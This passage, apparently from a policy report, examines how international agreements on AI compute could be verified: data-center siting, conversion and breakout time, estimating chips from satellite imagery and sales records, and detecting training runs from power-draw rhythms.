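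Later proposals address data centers more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities and from other kinds of computing. Inspectors could then visit without seeing military secrets, and unrelated computing would not affect readings of a site's power draw. The paper rates separating AI from other computing as highly feasible within one or two years. Together, the two rules would give civilian AI sites a recognizable deployment pattern, much as the move into silos did for missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would add checks of building designs, borrowed from nuclear inspections, to make sure a site has no hidden rooms of undeclared chips. It also suggests using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites, because data centers need many specialized parts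 besides chips.

Even if military and civilian chips were kept in separate buildings, a military customer could use the civilian site remotely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices built into the hardware that could check or restrict what a chip does. For example, they might prevent ordinary chips from training models on dangerous biological data. More speculatively, they might detect that a chip is operating a military drone and lock it. The paper also suggests that states may not need such devices if they trust their intelligence services to find all the relevant military facilities, but it acknowledges that some high-risk military uses may have no easily detected facility.

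*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more hopeful about limiting compute itself. It hypothesizes that the amount of compute is more closely related to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. If research confirmed this, a cap on military compute could form the basis of a treaty. But inspectors would still have to know which compute was military, and a government could evade the cap by running military work on a commercial cloud.

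Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think that the United States and China could verify a slowdown in AI development without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors with that much access could also look at customers and workloads, which reveal far more about purpose than the hardware does. The difficulty, as Vaynman and Volpe would predict, is that both governments would have to accept the exposure of valuable secrets.

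### Conversion time at the invented site

While a site's purpose remains unclear, an observer can still ask how long its owner would need to turn it to the use that the observer fears. This is its *conversion time*. For a use that requires training a new model, the computing part of it is

time = C / (N × s × u),

where C is the total FLOP that the training run requires, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilization, the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice.

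Suppose the owner of the invented site, with its 100,000 H100-class chips, decides to train a model for its defence customers. The run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times Ostrovsky's estimate for a recent frontier model. Each chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, half the speed used earlier, because this calculation assumes a more precise number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, the site performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finishes the run in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

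The table shows how the result changes with other invented values. Utilization stays at 40 percent throughout.

| Case | Chips | FLOP required | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 100,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| Twice as many chips | 200,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 72 days |
| Algorithms that need a third of the computation | 100,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48 days |
| Both improvements | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 24 days |
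| A site about the size of Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^26 | 10 days |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with 1 percent of the computation | 100,000 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.5 days |

The times for larger sites are somewhat too short, since utilization tends to fall as more chips exchange data. Outsiders can see a new hall in photographs, but they have a harder time accounting for better training methods, which can cut the conversion time by two thirds without any visible change to the site.

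If a site already serves a suitable model, its owner may not need to train anything before converting it to military use. The owner can disconnect the customers, connect the new users, and run the model on the same chips to summarize intelligence reports. The computing part of the conversion might then take hours or days. A busy commercial site can therefore have a much shorter conversion time than an idle site whose owner has no model, even though the busy site looks less suspicious.

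To convert civilian compute to military use, the owner may also need cleared staff and secure connections, and may have promised customers several months' notice. Hickey adds the costs of testing a model for military use and making it work with existing defence systems. In 2024, he thought improvements in civilian models only weakly improved military capability, because the models were not reliable enough for many military tasks and personnel would need retraining. He expected the link to strengthen as these barriers fell. A model that sorts documents for analysts faces far fewer barriers than one that controls weapons, so an estimate of conversion time means little unless it is for a particular use.

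### Limits based on breakout time

Nuclear experts have long used a similar measure called *breakout time*, the time from a state's decision to build a weapon until it has one. Brundage explains that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. Conversion time is broader because it applies to any change of use, whether or not it ends in a weapon.

A proposal from September 2026 would set limits on AI based on breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. It counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. Other schemes would cap the size of a training run or the number of chips a company may own. The proposal recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, to leave at least one year even if the estimate is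 badly wrong.

The margin is long because progress above the permitted level could speed up as it went on. A good AI model can help researchers build a better one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the rest. The proposal also treats chips and models as partial substitutes. A strong permitted model with N chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with 2N chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, regulators could restore the margin by ordering developers to destroy the strongest models or by reducing the number of chips that anyone may hold.

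This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove what a builder intends. Its main weakness is measurement. The formula above gives the time for a training run of known size, but nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model, or how much research would have to come first. The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI may be only one or two years away at current rates. If so, a margin of two to three years would require governments to destroy some existing models, which their owners would surely resist. The Iranian precedent is not entirely encouraging either. Levite (2021) wrote in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* that several developments since 2015 had cast doubt on the agreement's ability to keep Iran away from the nuclear threshold.

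Hidden chips would also shorten the real breakout time. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* estimates that, without active concealment, a pause in AI development would be enforceable as long as a prohibited training run needed more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller clusters could escape detection. At the speeds used above, 10,000 chips would take about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms cut the computation to a tenth, the same chips would take only 145 days, which is how long the whole hypothetical site takes with current algorithms. Limits on visible sites therefore become less useful as training becomes more efficient.

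### Powers to take over private compute

The law can shorten conversion time too. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew these powers periodically. Using them might allow a company to displace its customers without the usual notice.

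A priority order under the Defense Production Act is not the same as seizing a data center. The act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. It is uncertain how far a priority order would reach at a site full of other customers' data.

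China's powers are broader. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian facilities and equipment once it has ordered a mobilization, if its own reserves are insufficient. Owners must comply and are entitled to compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organizations to support state intelligence work, even in peacetime.

These laws make every large data center in either country a potential military asset, in a sense. But they do not help to interpret a particular buildup, because they apply equally to a site built for a chatbot and one built with a war in mind. Specific preparations, such as a contract that reserves part of a site for the government in an emergency or a drill in which staff move military work onto commercial chips, are more revealing. They would show that someone had planned for conversion to military use,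 and would also make it faster.

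## Estimating the size of a buildup from outside

The formula for conversion time requires the number of chips at a site and their speed, and many builders publish neither. Analysts can estimate both from satellite photographs, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. They use the size of this equipment to estimate the site's power, then the number of chips, and finally the computing speed. The estimate becomes less certain at each stage because the photographs show the cooling equipment but not the chips.

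### Finding the site and its parts

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from an announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then looks for it in satellite images. In one case its researchers knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site they had already found in Indiana.

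Three kinds of equipment, when they appear together, distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, which can also have a large, flat, pale roof. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in regular rows along the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey lot full of transformers and metal frames, although in China and the Gulf it may be indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

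To identify these parts, an analyst needs images with pixels no more than 50 centimeters wide. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels about 30 centimeters wide. Recent images this sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and when construction began.

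Nearby power equipment can be a poor guide to how much power a data center uses. A substation next to the site may serve a different customer, and some sites draw power from a plant many miles away. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's backup generators, and builders have traditionally installed enough to carry the full load. This is increasingly untrue at the largest AI sites, so adding up the generators there would underestimate the site's power use.

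### From fans to chips

Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's cooling capacity depends closely on visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. One building at Google's Omaha data center has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model uses these measurements to estimate a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

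The next two formulas are

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness, is the maximum power of the whole facility divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. Then

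number of chips = IT power / power per chip

compute = number of chips × speed per chip,

where the power per chip includes a share of the servers and network equipment around it.

Suppose an analyst sees five cooling towers like the ones in Omaha at the invented site from the earlier sections, and knows only that the site's chips are H100s. The towers can remove about 150 megawatts of heat. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2, the IT power is 125 megawatts, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 the facility needs 175 megawatts. Dividing the IT power by 1.27 kilowatts per H100 gives about 98,000 chips, which could perform a little under 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. The site has 100,000 chips, and the estimate is this close only because the analyst knew the chip type and guessed every ratio correctly.

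### How far the estimate can be off

The analyst has to recognize the type of cooling before measuring it. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because no building of that size could use so much, but a smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard design because it has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

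Even a correctly identified cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. Errors have been smaller in the cases where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, with the model's results falling between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same cases.

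The type of chip can matter even more. When Epoch AI doesn't know the type, it looks at which chips the owner was acquiring and assumes they go into service about three months after sale. The invented site's 125 megawatts would support about 150,000 H100-equivalents if its hardware were as efficient as that at Colossus 2, but about 60,000 with the Huawei chips described below. Allowing for a cooling error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction widens the range to between 43,000 and 210,000. The 145-day training run from the previous section could then take anywhere from ten weeks to eleven months, which is a large difference to an observer worried about a quick conversion to military use.

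Other records can narrow the range. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. These gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Contractors and grid operators sometimes disclose useful figures too, but some of the best evidence comes from the builder. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note on Colossus 2, which concludes that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running. Epoch inferred this from turbines that looked connected, the lack of construction around them, and earlier posts by Elon Musk. The turbines help check whether the site had power, but the chip count depends heavily on whether Musk told the truth.

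### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' study compares images of two sites with what companies and utilities had published about them. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, on a site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows a perimeter and disturbed ground, so the claim that work had begun was accurate.

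Khazna said in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows large stretches of bare ground where the eastern part of the building was to stand. Builders still appeared to be laying the foundation in late May, and the metal framework neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it thinks the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

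Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Khazna first said that the Ajman site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. An observer who relied on the original announcement would have counted 100 megawatts there more than a year too early.

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts, and the study inferred that the third could also supply about 150 because it was roughly the same size as the larger one. The utility later put the total at 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's cooling method gives 200 to 500 megawatts for the same site. That range contains the published figure but is wide, equivalent to about 110,000 to 280,000 chips if all were H100s and the peak PUE were 1.4. The comparison is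 also a weak test of the method, because the study's author had helped to annotate images for Epoch AI and the utility's figure excluded power generated on site.

The most consequential discovery concerned that on-site power. Musk's company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. Critics of the site had arranged a flight to take the photographs, though according to the study, the turbines could also have been counted from satellite images. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs were decisive because observers could compare the count with the number in the permits, but they have no such number for most of what they want to know about a compute buildup.

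Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support a broad estimate of capacity. The two positions are fairly close. Heim and Pilz are right that chip type is hard to determine from images alone, since Epoch AI bases its estimates of chip type on sales data and company statements. They are also right about power consumption, because an analyst can count the cooling fans but cannot measure how fast they are turning. The biggest improvement in later work has been in estimating a site's maximum power, which is often enough to distinguish a large buildup from a very large one.

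### Horinger: similar power, less compute

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the whole method to a Chinese site, where permits and company reports are scarcer. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. One building in the North zone has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment, while the roofs in the other two zones are crowded with it. Servers with powerful AI chips tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone is unlikely to hold them. An estimate based only on building area would have included that zone.

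The four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling have an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, reduces this to about 216 megawatts because about 76 percent of racks in the wider district are reportedly occupied. Excluding one building that showed no sign of operating lowers the estimate to about 170 megawatts. The occupancy adjustment is uncertain, since Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours.

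Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the racks contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, assuming four months between sale and use. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

One comparison put Horinger's estimated compute at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The share would be a little over 5 percent using the nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026, although Horinger has almost 14 percent of Colossus 2's power. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain by a factor of four, but even the top of its interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute, so the ranking of the two sites is much more certain than the estimate itself.

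The table compares power and compute at several sites, including figures from Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* and *Google Omaha*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 | 151,000 | 1,140 |
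| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | about 1.5 million | 1,200 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

Meta's site at Eagle Mountain has nearly twice Horinger's compute but uses less power. An observer who assumed that Horinger's full 286 megawatts powered hardware like that at Colossus 2 would estimate that Huawei had about 340,000 H100-equivalents there, more than four times the best estimate. This error would make a Chinese buildup look far more threatening than it is.

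Growth in a single site's power can also be a poor guide to growth in its compute. Epoch AI expects power at Google's Omaha site to increase by two thirds by 2028 and compute to increase four and a half times, as newer chips arrive. It expects another building at Horinger to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, partly because Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes.

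The H100-equivalent is also biased, because it measures only arithmetic speed. A model has to read a large part of its stored values from memory to write each word of a reply, so inference often depends more on how quickly the chip can move data than on how quickly it can calculate. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with very fast memory but about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, or about 224,000 H100-equivalents, and argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving a model. The unit would therefore understate how well a ministry could run a finished model for thousands of analysts on a stock of H20s.

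### Counting chips from the supply side

Analysts can also start from the factories that make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of fabrication plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20. There are far fewer of these plants than data centers, and their output limits how many chips anyone can have.

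Sales records then show how that total is divided among buyers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The chips' locations are less well known. When Epoch AI's data center database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and it is still estimated to cover less than half. Some of the rest is at unmapped sites, and some may be in storage, including any stockpiled chips.

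Customs records can add a shipment's date, declared value and destination. They work best for countries that import nearly all their chips, where a sudden rise in server imports may be visible before a new data hall opens. But tariff categories often group AI servers with other computers, and the declared recipient may be a distributor who sells to dozens of customers. Suppliers' disclosures can be more specific. For example, a contractor may tell investors which data center it is working on, or an equipment maker may report an order so large that only one known project could account for it.

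Analysts can also check a site estimate against chip sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the buildings operating at Horinger would account for about 11 percent of them, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. An estimate of two million chips from the cooling model would have been clearly wrong, because it is more than double the estimated sales. The check is not fully independent, though, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales data to help decide which chips to assume were in the building.

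National production figures can show something photographs cannot, which is whether a country is falling behind a rival even as its own chip output grows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even with this fivefold rise, it calculates, Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 percent. The article argues for keeping American export controls, but it deliberately uses production figures that favour Huawei.

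### The smallest sites that imagery can find

Satellite estimates and power records work best on very large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100 chips need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Hundreds of data centers worldwide use more than that, and most data center electricity is used for things other than AI.

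The detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents from the previous section corresponds to about 10 megawatts, the same limit Koopmanschap and Barten give. Below that size, cooling equipment is less distinctive and there are many more buildings to examine. Their figure comes from a single open study, in which an automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites than public researchers can, because they have sharper images and non-public sources.

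The limit in megawatts also allows for more compute every year. Chips have been gaining about 1.6 times as much performance per watt annually, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so 10 megawatts of new chips would do about four times as much work after three years. How much this matters depends on the use. A site with 5,000 H100-class chips would need about eight years for the large training run timed in the previous section, but only a month for the fine-tuning job. An observer can therefore be fairly confident of noticing a site built to train a frontier model, but much less confident of noticing one that adapts or runs an existing model.

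### What size and timing reveal about purpose

A size estimate is most useful for ruling out purposes. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete that same large run in about six months, if they worked together as efficiently as the formula assumes. The site could therefore be used for frontier training or for serving millions of customers. The chips in a site's total may not all work as one machine, because Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center whether or not a network connects them.

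Cooling density reveals a little more about use, since it separates AI hardware from ordinary computing, as it did in the North zone. Cottier and Bye needed Huawei's documents to learn that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and they still expect it to serve many kinds of user. The entry for Google's Omaha site names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. The photographs gave almost no evidence of who the compute at either site is for.

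Analysts can use the timing of construction to test particular explanations for a buildup. Builders began clearing land at Horinger on 8 October 2023, nine days before Washington announced tighter controls on AI chips, so the new rules cannot have prompted the project, although the restrictions of 2022 or fear of further ones might have. This kind of argument depends on accurate dates, but people buy sharp images of a site less often than satellites pass over it. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, marks every date on which someone examined a site and treats the line between those dates as inference. One of Horinger's buildings still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and was operating by 12 May, so the date it began operating is uncertain by about two months.

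A company's haste can also be a clue to how it intends to use its chips. If it brings in 35 gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, it probably wants the chips running soon, which fits a planned use better than a reserve for later. This would have been a reasonable inference about Colossus 1 in the spring of 2025, but it was out of date once the company leased the site to Anthropic.

Thermal cameras on satellites can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, published one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, and presented it as near-real-time evidence of activity inside. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite most likely took the image in 2023. It shows heat at the cooling systems and substations, much as an image of a busy AI site might. An observer could not tell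 from the image alone that the data center belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

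## Telling what the chips are doing

A thermal image can show that a site is running, but as the Texas bitcoin mine shows, that reveals little about what its chips are doing. Readings of the site's electricity use, taken several times a second, can reveal more. When thousands of chips train one model together, their power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving a finished model to many users normally produces irregular demand.

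### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, developers divide each batch of text among thousands of chips. Each chip uses its share to calculate how the model's values should change. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can start on the next batch. They run near full power while they calculate and draw less power while they exchange results. One round takes about a second, and a training run repeats it for days or months.

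Estimates of the drop differ. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoother power supplies, puts it at about 80 percent for an H100. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes about 30 percent in its model of training power. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, the number at the invented site. The 30 percent assumption implies a swing of a little over 20 megawatts there, which is still a large change to happen every second.

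Engineers have seen such power swings at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a working cluster with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. When one training job occupies most of the chips, their power swings add up across the data center and can threaten the stability of the grid.

Requests to a chatbot arrive at unpredictable times and vary in length. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how the chips serving them shift rapidly between reading prompts, generating text at lower power, and idling. The software also regroups the requests at every step, so no cycle lasts long. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likewise reports that a data center operator can anticipate the power swings from scheduling a training job, but that the variation in serving is random.

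### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could find this rhythm in the power demand of a whole facility. They had no recordings from a large training site, so they simulated some, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and a model of their own for serving. In each five-minute recording, one large job accounted for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power, and several small training jobs ran in the background. The task was to tell whether the large job was training or serving.

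The rhythm of a real run drifts because every round waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours. In the simulation, a search for a peak at a single frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a technique from passive sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

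Their software cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly demand varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then picks one frequency in each frame so as to maximize

score = (sum of L − sum of J) / 36.

L is how far the signal at the chosen frequency stands above the typical level in its frame, on a logarithmic scale. J is how far the chosen frequency moves from one frame to the next, in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. Random noise also has peaks, but they rarely line up from frame to frame, so the penalty for moving keeps their score low.

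The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of recordings without a large training job would exceed it. At that threshold, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. Concealment is possible, but in small-scale experiments the concealment techniques that worked best against the meter needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. If that increase held at full scale, the 145-day run at the invented site would take between nine and eighteen months.

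The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32 percent when readings were averaged over a full second, because that smooths away most of a once-a-second cycle. The power supplies in the GB200 cluster average their readings over one second, so an inspector there would need a separate meter even if the owner handed over every record.

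### Measuring closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. The clearest sign of training was the brief moment when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that never occurs in inference.

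In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second, to distinguish training from other work. Their accuracy was 98.2 percent across 1,404 runs on nine chip models.

| | Source of the readings | Evidence | Undisguised training | Hardest disguised training |
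|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the facility's supply | Simulated recordings | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's supply cables | Recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy over three kinds of work | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy overall, including disguised runs; 3% false alarms | 43–87% detected |

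It is more useful to compare the methods by the access they require than by their percentages, because the tests measured different things and the researchers did not try equally hard to defeat them. The built-in sensors are easy to read, but the owner's software delivers the readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only with tamper-resistant hardware. A probe avoids that problem but requires an inspector beside the machines, and fitting one to each of 100,000 chips would be impractical. A facility meter covers the whole site with one instrument, but its signal is less detailed.

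Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector first records a chip's supply current while it does the work its owner has declared, then later looks for departures from that recording. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it depends on a sound original recording. If the recording omits some of the declared work, constant alarms show the inspector that something is wrong, but if the owner has corrupted the recording, the method can miss undeclared work without any warning.

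### How much computing a meter can account for

It is easier to tell what kind of work chips are running than how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies how much undeclared computing an owner could run before total energy use exceeded what the declared work might explain. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. If the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, a reading of 100 might mean that it used all 100, or that it used 80 and undeclared work used the other 20.

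They express hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. From measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, they calculated a worst case of 1.16 and showed that an owner could hide at least 0.41. The worst case exceeds 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared one. If the inspector can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the owner accepts further restrictions, the worst case falls to as low as 0.059.

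At the invented site, 0.41 of full speed would be about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly the rate assumed for the 145-day training run. A total energy reading might therefore be consistent with a hidden run of that size alongside the declared work. The danger is smaller if the hidden operations use a format too imprecise for training, and a run that large would probably produce a rhythm too. But where an owner is allowed to train small models, the rhythm alone would not show whether a run exceeded the limit.

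### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 sites claim only to serve models, and 5 of them secretly train. An inspector records each for five minutes with the facility meter. At 96 percent detection, the test flags about 5 of the 5. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it also flags about 10 of the 995 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is really training is

(0.005 × 0.96) / (0.005 × 0.96 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33.

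Two thirds of the flagged sites are innocent, even though the test is right about 99 percent of the time. A flag is still useful because it raises the probability that a site is secretly training from 0.5 percent to 33 percent. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of about 3 percent, the inspector would flag about 30 innocent sites, and only one flag in seven would be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 sites were secretly training, the facility meter would flag about 192 of them and only 8 innocent sites. The probability that a flag is correct therefore depends heavily on how common secret training is, which the meter cannot measure.

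Retesting the flagged sites helps a great deal if the errors are independent. A second recording would flag nearly all of the guilty sites again, but only about one innocent site in every ten such surveys. Watching continuously and reacting to any single alarm would not work, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would have a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

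Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence. For each period they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent recordings that scored at least as high. They convert p into a factor, 1 / (2√p), multiply the factors together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical innocent period has a p of about 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, so it shrinks the product. A period that outscores all 5,000 innocent recordings has a factor of about 35, and two of those in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

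In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms. In one day, it would wrongly flag one or two of the 1,000 sites. It would catch about four of the five guilty sites, even if all five used the most effective concealment the researchers found. The remaining risk is that errors at the same site are not independent. If a site's ordinary equipment has a training-like cycle, the site will score high in every period, and watching it longer will make the inspector more confident of the wrong answer.

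### What could produce a wrong reading

Kimpson and colleagues mention several ordinary loads that might do this: repetitive non-AI programs, bulk evaluations of a model, and groups of servers that only read prompts. The A100's power management also produces a slow cycle, though it should be faint at a site with thousands of chips. Inspectors could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave observatories do for interference from their instruments, but compiling it would require access to the site.

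Observers are also likely to miss training that is taking place. Operators already smooth the swings in power draw during training to protect the grid, and at the GB200 cluster this removed the pulses completely. A site with no visible rhythm may therefore be training even if its operator isn't trying to hide it. A meter closer to the chips would solve the problem in some cases but not all.

The detection rates are predictions until someone tests the method on a real facility. Ko and Zhu's model draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues did not check their model of serving against any. If real serving is steadier or more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will change. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public power recordings of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips at ten readings a second, which is fast enough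 to show the rhythm. However, the recordings come from individual computing nodes, and the paper's facility-level profiles are modelled, not measured.

The greatest practical obstacle is access. Analysts can estimate a facility's maximum power from images, but a meter has to be installed at the facility, which normally requires the owner's consent or an agreement that obliges the owner to accept the meter.

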